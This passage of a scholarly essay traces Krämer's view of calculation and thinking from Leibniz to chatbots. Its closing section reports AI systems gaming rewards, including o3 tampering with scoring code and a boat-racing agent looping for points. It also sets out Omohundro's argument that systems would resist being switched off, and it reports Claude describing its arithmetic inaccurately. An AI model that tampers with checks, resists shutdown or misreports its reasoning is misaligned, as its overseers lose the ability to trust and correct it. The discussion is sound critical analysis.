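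The thought experiment has the opposite result for calculation. Leibniz's calculating machine contains a drum with nine teeth of different lengths. If the operator sets it to 4 and turns the crank, four of the teeth engage a small gear and move the result wheel forward by four places. A visitor inside an enlarged version would see why the machine adds correctly. If some reasoning consists of steps like these, the mill argument is no objection to explaining those steps mechanically.

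The visitor would still find nothing that makes the position of a wheel represent four florins. In the calculating machine, that meaning comes from the person who reads the result. Krämer's defender can say that a computational theory has to explain how symbols have meaning for the system itself, and that Leibniz thought no arrangement of parts could give them that meaning.

Gerhard Strube, a cognitive scientist who spoke at the same round table as Krämer in 1992, offered one answer. He defended Newell and Simon's hypothesis for thought, memory and language, but conceded that a program connected to the world only by a keyboard and a screen has a very deficient relation to it. An autonomous system would have to perceive its surroundings and act on them. If meaning depends partly on such connections, a visitor who searches only the inside of the machine will miss it. Leibniz would not have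 accepted this answer, because his metaphysics assumes that perception requires a substance without parts. The mill illustrates that assumption but does not prove it.

### The soul as an automaton

Krämer reports that, in Leibniz's words, people become "spiritual automata" when they use calculi in their thinking. She takes the phrase to describe someone who surrenders to mechanical operations with signs. Leibniz used it more broadly in his *Theodicy* (1710). There he calls the human soul a kind of spiritual automaton, in which everything is certain and determined in advance, so the phrase applies even to people who have never learned to calculate.

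Later in the *Theodicy*, however, Leibniz says that these automata do not operate mechanically. In his time, "automaton" meant a thing that moves itself. Dumas Primbault, in *An Ink–and–Paper Automaton* (2019), quotes Christopher Noble's comparison of the soul with a mechanical automaton. Both move spontaneously by an internal principle, both are products of design, and both can act spontaneously without acting voluntarily. The quoted comparison does not include operating on symbols among these features, each of which Leibniz adapted to a simple, immaterial soul.

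Leibniz's account of how souls act is a better defence of Krämer's position than his mill argument, because it distinguishes the soul even from an immaterial computer. One could object that the mill argument rules out only material machines. Leibniz also held that every substance contains a law that produces the whole series of its states, and a modern reader may compare such a law to a program. But a program transforms symbols by their form, whereas in the *Monadology* souls act through appetites, ends and means. One perception leads to another because of what the soul strives for, so the content of its states matters.

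Dumas Primbault finds a more direct counterexample in *De Affectibus* ("On the Affects"), a manuscript Leibniz wrote between 10 and 12 April 1679, partly in response to Descartes's treatise on the passions. Leibniz states that an affect is in the mind what impetus, or impulse of motion, is in a body. A series of thoughts continues unless a passion opposes it, much as a moving body continues unless something stops it. Dumas Primbault calls this a conceptual mechanization of thinking and argues that Leibniz's rationalism was computational "through and through".

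The manuscript shows that Leibniz once used mechanics as a model for the mind, although Krämer states that he explicitly excluded machines from this role. This does not imply that he considered thinking to be computation. A rolling ball obeys laws of motion without calculating anything, and the laws in the manuscript likewise concern what drives thoughts and what resists them. Dumas Primbault also points out that Leibniz worked through definitions and syllogisms step by step on the page. This is evidence of how he reasoned about the mind in writing, which Krämer would class as an external technique.

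### Abstract procedures and individual minds

Finally, the distinction between essence and existence supports Krämer's conclusion. According to Krämer, a calculus is a procedure that anyone can use, whereas thinking is something a particular being does from its own point of view. Minds in the full sense are also self-conscious and have a will.

*Berechenbare Vernunft* approaches the same topic from Leibniz's theory of identity. Its table of contents lists a section of about five pages on the principle of the identity of indiscernibles and "the exclusion of the individual from formal knowledge". The principle holds that no two things share all their properties. Leibniz liked to tell of a gentleman who searched the palace garden at Herrenhausen for two leaves exactly alike and found none. A calculus deals with things that are interchangeable, as one 7 is with another, but by Leibniz's principle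 no existing individual is completely interchangeable with another. A finite analysis also cannot exhaust an individual's infinitely many properties.

These considerations show that no calculus completely describes a particular mind. Krämer's charge of a category mistake goes further, but it would also apply to physicists who use Galileo's law of falling bodies to describe a particular stone, since the law is abstract and the stone is an individual. They make no category mistake, although the law leaves out the stone's colour and history. A psychologist could describe in the same way how someone adds two numbers, without claiming to describe everything about that person.

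Krämer might reply that a stone's colour is irrelevant to its fall, whereas a mind without a point of view would not be a mind. This is a serious objection to treating a computational description as a full theory of the mind, but a more limited theory, about the steps people take in mental arithmetic or in drawing conclusions, can leave the point of view aside. For the historical question, Krämer needs only the simpler observation that recommending calculation as a method is not the same as claiming that the mind calculates.

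### Turing and "mental symbolism"

Krämer calls Turing's step a shift from operative to "mental symbolism". People had before operated with symbols on paper, and theorists now placed such operations inside the mind. The 1996 article only names this shift, but Krämer had published a separate study of how the paradigm arose, "Denken als Rechenprozedur" ("Thinking as a Calculating Procedure"), in the journal *Kognitionswissenschaft* in 1991.

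Turing's work contains both sides of the contrast. In his 1936 paper on computable numbers, he analysed what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. Each step depends on the symbols the person sees and on his "state of mind", and Turing assumed that the number of relevant states is finite. He then replaced the state of mind with a note of instructions, so that the person could leave, forget the task and later resume from the note. This analysis of written calculation fits Krämer's idea of a symbolic machine.

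She cites a later text for the shift to the mind, Turing's "Intelligent Machinery", written in 1948 and published only after his death. In it he compares an infant's cortex to an unorganized machine that training can organize. This is a claim about people, not only about their methods. But the machines he has in mind are networks of simple connected units, which need not contain mental representations, so the label "mental symbolism" better suits the later work of Newell, Simon and the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

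Turing's priority is doubtful for another reason. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already described networks of nerve cells as carrying out logical operations in 1943, and related these networks to Turing's machines of 1936. Boole is also a difficult case for Krämer. He opened *The Laws of Thought* (1854) by saying he would investigate the mental operations by which people reason. He admitted that people often violate the laws he found, so for him they were norms as well as descriptions. Frege fits her account much better, since he insisted that logic is not a study of mental processes. Turing's distinctive contribution was to explain exactly, and in general terms, what a mechanical procedure is, which gave others a definite way to claim that the mind carries out such procedures.

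### Other lines of descent

Meier-Oeser begins his history with the wish to be free of mental labour. In 1645 Blaise Pascal advertised his calculating machine as a third method, besides the pen and counters, that required no mental effort. Someone using a pen or counters has to know the rules for moving the signs, whereas the wheels of Pascal's machine embody the rules, so the user only enters the numbers and supplies the motion. Leibniz reported that he got the idea for his own machine from a pedometer, which counts steps without any thought from the walker. He then promised that his universal language would bring the same relief.

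Meier-Oeser agrees with Krämer that Leibniz sought to perfect mental functions in external signs, not in the mind itself. He notes that the universal language remained a form of writing, so calling it a machine was mostly metaphorical. But he describes its user as part of the machine, because the intellect provides the movement and the writing directs it. This explains how mechanical reasoning could seem to replace thinking without anyone believing that the mind is a machine. Pascal said that his machine's effects come closer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing it does would justify saying it has a will.

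Levin focuses instead on Leibniz's art of invention. Leibniz complained that Descartes's method helped only people who were already talented, and he wanted a procedure that would let anyone discover new truths. Levin connects this wish to produce the unknown with current creative uses of AI, but also stresses that the knower gives up some control to a formal system. Jonathan Swift mocked such hopes in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), where a professor has built a frame of blocks with words on them. By turning its handles, even the most ignorant person can write books on philosophy or law.

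Resemblance between ideas does not establish influence. Boole developed his algebra without knowing Leibniz's unpublished logical drafts. Leibniz published only the basics of binary arithmetic, not his plans for a binary calculator. Frege did mention Leibniz's project for a universal language in the preface to his *Begriffsschrift* (1879), which introduced his logical notation, but he thought Leibniz had underestimated the project's difficulties. Leibniz's influence on machines is easier to trace, because engineers used his stepped drum in mechanical calculators for about two hundred years.

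## Krämer's later reading of AI, from symbolic programs to chatbots

Krämer ends her 1996 article on Leibniz by suggesting that the computer is best regarded as a medium of human knowledge, rather than as a tool or a model of the human mind. In this sense, a tool does better what people already do well, while a medium gives them experiences they would not have without it. She later compared the computer to a microscope or telescope for data.

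The proposal covered only symbolic AI, programs that carry out rules people have written down. Chatbots run on large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody writes down the rules by which chatbots answer. Krämer therefore extended her history to chatbots through writing, which they share with written arithmetic.

### From arithmetic to cultural techniques

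A cultural technique is a socially learned practice in which people use symbols as tools. Krämer and Bredekamp set out the concept in an essay first published in German in 2003, in which they argue against the habit of treating culture as a text to interpret. They point out that the word "culture" once referred to tilling fields and tending gardens. People who master a cultural technique can do something without necessarily knowing why it works, and the skill becomes a habit of eye and hand.

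Such a practice can also produce new theoretical objects, and Krämer and Bredekamp give imaginary numbers as an example. In the sixteenth century, the usual formula for the equation x³ = 15x + 4 led to square roots of negative numbers, which had no satisfactory interpretation until much later. Rafael Bombelli calculated with them anyway. The formula gave him x as the sum of the cube roots of 2 + √−121 and 2 − √−121. He found that these cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. When they are added, the square roots cancel, leaving x = 4, which solves the equation.

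The definition does not mention numbers, so it also covers musical notation, maps and card catalogues. Krämer's most useful example for the later argument is the telephone directory. A person can find a name in it by comparing letters one after another, without knowing what the name means or who bears it. Ordinary writing therefore also permits operations that ignore meaning. But looking up a name only locates text that someone has already written, whereas a chatbot produces new text.

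### Flattening

Krämer takes up that problem in her 2025 essay *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, published in the *Philosophy & Digitality* issue *LLMs and the Patterns of Human Language Use*. She starts from what she calls the cultural technique of flattening, in which people project things and relations onto inscribed surfaces, where they can survey and rearrange them.

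In *Die Nicht-Vernunft der Chatbots* ("The Non-Reason of Chatbots"), the slides for a Cologne lecture of January 2024, Krämer starts from the human body to explain why losing a dimension helps. People cannot see or control what lies behind them. A surface has no "behind", so everything on it is in view, and people can carry it around and share it. A surface can also turn time into space, as on a historian's timeline, where two events a century apart are a hand's breadth from each other.

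She thinks the computer continues this practice. Ada Lovelace wrote her 1843 program for Charles Babbage's unbuilt machine as a table. Computers today search and combine inscriptions on a scale no reader could manage.

### Meaning as distance

Krämer begins her explanation of machine learning with a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The program represents each picture as a point and learns to compute a line between the two groups of points. The closer a picture is to the line, the more doubtful its classification. The program thus calculates as a distance what people treat as a difference in meaning, and it needs no information about experiences such as being scratched by a cat.

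She applies the same idea to the German word "Bank", which can mean a financial institution or a bench. Nearby words such as "customer" and "credit" make the institution the likelier meaning, while "pond" and "trees" make the bench likelier. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a calculation can distinguish the two meanings. "Kredit" (credit) is at the point (6, 0), "Teich" (pond) is at (0, 6) and "Bank" is halfway between them at (3, 3). The calculation then moves "Bank" halfway towards whichever word accompanies it.

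| Context | Position of "Bank" | Distance to "Kredit" | Distance to "Teich" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| "Kredit" | (4.5, 1.5) | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| "Teich" | (1.5, 4.5) | 6.4 | 2.1 |

A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, does something similar in many successive layers. It also calculates how strongly each word in the context should affect the others. Its axes rarely have labels as simple as "money" or "park".

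Krämer mistakenly writes that the vector space in which these points lie has as many axes as the model has parameters. Each axis corresponds to one of the numbers that locate a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The parameters are all the numbers that training adjusts, including the starting position of every token and the weights that determine how it moves. The example above has two axes, but placing three words takes six parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and located each token with 12,288 numbers. A space with one axis per parameter does exist in the theory of machine learning, but each point in it represents an entire model, and training moves the model from one point to another.

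Her argument about distance still holds after the correction, but the comparison with flattening is weaker even with the right number of axes. A surface is useful to people because they can take it in at a glance, and nobody can survey a space with 12,288 dimensions. Language models and written pages both use discrete signs that one could write down in a list, so the models continue the history of writing more clearly than the history of flat surfaces.

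Krämer also claims that models can extract information no text states. A model trained on enough texts about Europe could estimate the distance from Palermo to Berlin even if no document gave it. Research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark supports this claim. In 2023 they showed that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal vectors of Meta's Llama 2 models.

### One text, two treatments

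Krämer had earlier distinguished writing that records speech from writing used to perform operations, such as algebra. With chatbots, she argues, a single written language can be treated in two ways. People divide a text into words and sentences and interpret them, while machines divide it into tokens and calculate which token is likely to come next. She compares this to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, but not as a tortoise. The drawing itself allows both views, and both treatments likewise rest on features the text really has.

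The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov demonstrated statistical patterns in text in 1913, when he counted vowels and consonants in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. The next letter was a vowel about 13 percent of the time after a vowel and about 66 percent of the time after a consonant. Krämer (2025), in *Der Stachel des Digitalen* ("The Barb of the Digital"), observes that readers produce and reproduce such patterns without noticing them, and must overlook them to read fluently.

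This is why she considers the "meaning-blindness" of machines productive. A program that ignores meaning can find regularities in a whole library that someone reading for meaning would miss. Chatbots use these regularities to generate text, and people then restore the meaning by interpreting it, just as passengers read the characters on an airport display as departures. People also have long practice in setting meaning aside, since written arithmetic requires it. But Nunn (2025), in his review of her book, *»Der Stachel des Digitalen«*, points out that people who calculate return to the meaning afterwards, whereas on Krämer's account chatbots never do. She therefore leaves it to people to judge whether the output is true. She also prefers the term "technical mediation" to "communication", because a chatbot has no intentions and does not understand what it produces.

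Krämer calls tokens meaningless units, but a frequent word is often a single token, and training gives it a position that reflects how people use it. She also treats writing as the basis of the whole process, but in 2021 Kushal Lakhotia and colleagues trained a language model without any text, using sound recordings that a program had divided into discrete units. Statistical language generation needs discrete units, and writing is the most convenient source of them but not the only one.

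### Gunkel and Fazi

The philosopher of technology David Gunkel draws a more radical conclusion from the fact that chatbots work with text alone. He asks how sure people can be that they themselves ever reach anything beyond their signs. He thinks chatbots expose a prejudice in Western philosophy, which gave speech priority over writing and traced every text to an author who meant something by it.

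Krämer accepts the criticism of that tradition but thinks Gunkel reintroduces anthropomorphism by treating the chatbot as a key to human language, much as earlier researchers treated the computer as a key to the human mind. She replies that people do not live in a purely textual universe, because they have bodies with a metabolism and live among other bodies. This is compatible with the argument in her work on Leibniz that people have no access to things without some representation, as long as representations include more than text. For example, someone who burns a hand on a stove may need concepts to describe what happened, but did not learn about the heat by reading.

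M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of digital media, starts from the concept of synthesis in Kant and Hegel, for whom the mind forms many elements into a unity. She argues that chatbots do something comparable by computation, and so work with real language and meaning instead of faking them. Krämer adopts Fazi's phrase "synoptic computing" but objects to using the human mind as the model once again. She proposes tracing chatbots instead to the art of combining signs, from Llull to Leibniz. That tradition treated manipulating symbols as a route to knowledge outside the mind. It also fits Krämer's aim of explaining chatbots without terms from the philosophy of mind, but she only sketches the connection and immediately names a difficulty with it.

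### Where the line from Leibniz breaks

The difficulty is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of an expression is determined by its parts and how they are joined. Anyone who knows what 27, 14 and the multiplication sign stand for can work out 27 × 14 wherever it occurs. Leibniz's art of combination presupposes a formal language that follows this principle. Krämer concedes that language models no longer do. In these models, what "Bank" contributes to a sentence depends on the surrounding text in ways nobody specified in advance.

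The break occurs at the level of language rather than arithmetic. Once training has fixed the parameters, a model computes the probabilities of the next token by multiplying and adding, which a clerk could in principle do on paper. For GPT-3, at one multiplication every ten seconds, the clerk would need about 55,000 years per token. In Krämer's terms this is still a symbolic machine, but one for numbers. The clerk could do every step correctly and still produce a false sentence, because the arithmetic only determines how probable a token is.

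A language model follows a blind procedure, as Leibniz's calculus does, but lacks his guarantee that correct steps from true premises lead to a true result. This difference matters more for Krämer's genealogy than compositionality does. People can recover the guarantee by having a model write a proof in a formal language and a separate program check every line, which amounts to adding a calculus of Leibniz's kind.

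In *Digitalism as a cultural technique*, an undated essay for the Goethe-Institut, Krämer describes another break. Algebra was once a "great and hidden art" but became teachable when mathematicians could write down its rules. A program trained to recognize cats reverses this development. It performs well, but according to Krämer nobody can work out from its output what internal model of a cat it has formed. She softens the contrast by noting that written arithmetic also let people calculate without understanding why the rules work. But a merchant who wondered why carrying works could ask a mathematician, while no expert can explain most of what a trained network does.

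### What researchers find inside the models

Krämer's claim that reconstruction is impossible is too strong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at some of its answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The researchers found internal activity representing Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the model remains mostly opaque.

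They also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, while another determined its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one. It had learned to reproduce the textbook explanation of written addition, but it calculated differently.

The Texas experiment contradicts the claim that the model is "meaning-blind" only if the term means that nothing in the model corresponds to differences in meaning. Krämer's own example of "Bank" also contradicts the claim in this sense. The model could still be meaning-blind in the sense that it does not interpret its signs as being about a real city. Durt, Froese and Fuchs offer a way to reconcile the findings by arguing that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, which language models can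 capture without having a mind. Krämer, who later edited the journal issue on language models with Christoph Durt, comes close to this position when she grants such models non-human forms of meaning and understanding, although her term "meaning-blindness" obscures how much she concedes.

### Agents that act outside the text

Krämer writes that language models have no reference to the world, "at least at the current stage", and she leaves image generation aside. Models in 2026 also take in photographs and screenshots, run programs and operate websites. An agent that writes software can run it, receive an error message and change the code. The message depends on what the program did, not only on what people once wrote. This partly meets Strube's 1992 demand that an autonomous system perceive its surroundings and act on them.

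Krämer could answer that a photograph also reaches the model as numbers, and that a machine without a body or needs does not share in the life that gives words their importance. This would fit what she says against Gunkel. It supports the claim that machines do not take part in human life as people do, but not her description of chatbots as enclosed in a purely textual universe.

Agents also disrupt the division of labour she describes, in which the machine calculates and a person interprets. When another program carries out a model's command, the output has an effect before anyone has read it. Her comparison with an airport display fits a chatbot's answer much better than it fits a command that deletes a file.

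### Anthropomorphism and fear

In 1996 Krämer traced both the overestimation of machines and the fear of them to the idea that they substitute for human beings. In her 2025 essay she makes the same argument about chatbots. She says that people who see AI as human-like see it as a rival that will replace or disempower them, and overlook that machines are useful because they differ from people.

She has kept to this view in her most recent talks. In 2026 the University of Düsseldorf's AI centre, HeiCAD, invited her to a series for the seventieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference, where the field of AI got its name. The abstract in HeiCAD's *Beyond Human-Machine Competition* calls the founders' aim of making computers mimic the human mind a misunderstanding, and traces today's sense of competition and fear of being overwhelmed to that aim. c:o/re's *Artificial Intelligence as Cultural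 Technique*, the abstract of her lecture in Aachen on 22 July 2026, stresses the continuity of writing but also mentions the "radical, disruptive novelty" of everyday AI use.

The diagnosis fits some fears, such as the idea that machines will come to resent their makers, but not the best-known arguments about risk from advanced AI. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and to prevent others from switching it off, since both help it reach the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine very unlike a human being, whose only goal is to make paperclips. These arguments assume that a system is effective at choosing actions by their results. They do not depend on whether it understands language as people do.

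A badly chosen measure of success can cause something similar on a small scale. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In 2025 the independent evaluator METR reported that, in some of its tests, OpenAI's model o3 had tampered with the code that timed or scored its work instead of solving the task as intended.

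Krämer's claim that AI is an alien form of intelligence can even strengthen such concerns. If a chatbot produces considerate sentences by a process unlike human thinking, those sentences are weak evidence that it will act with the restraint we would expect from a person who said the same things.
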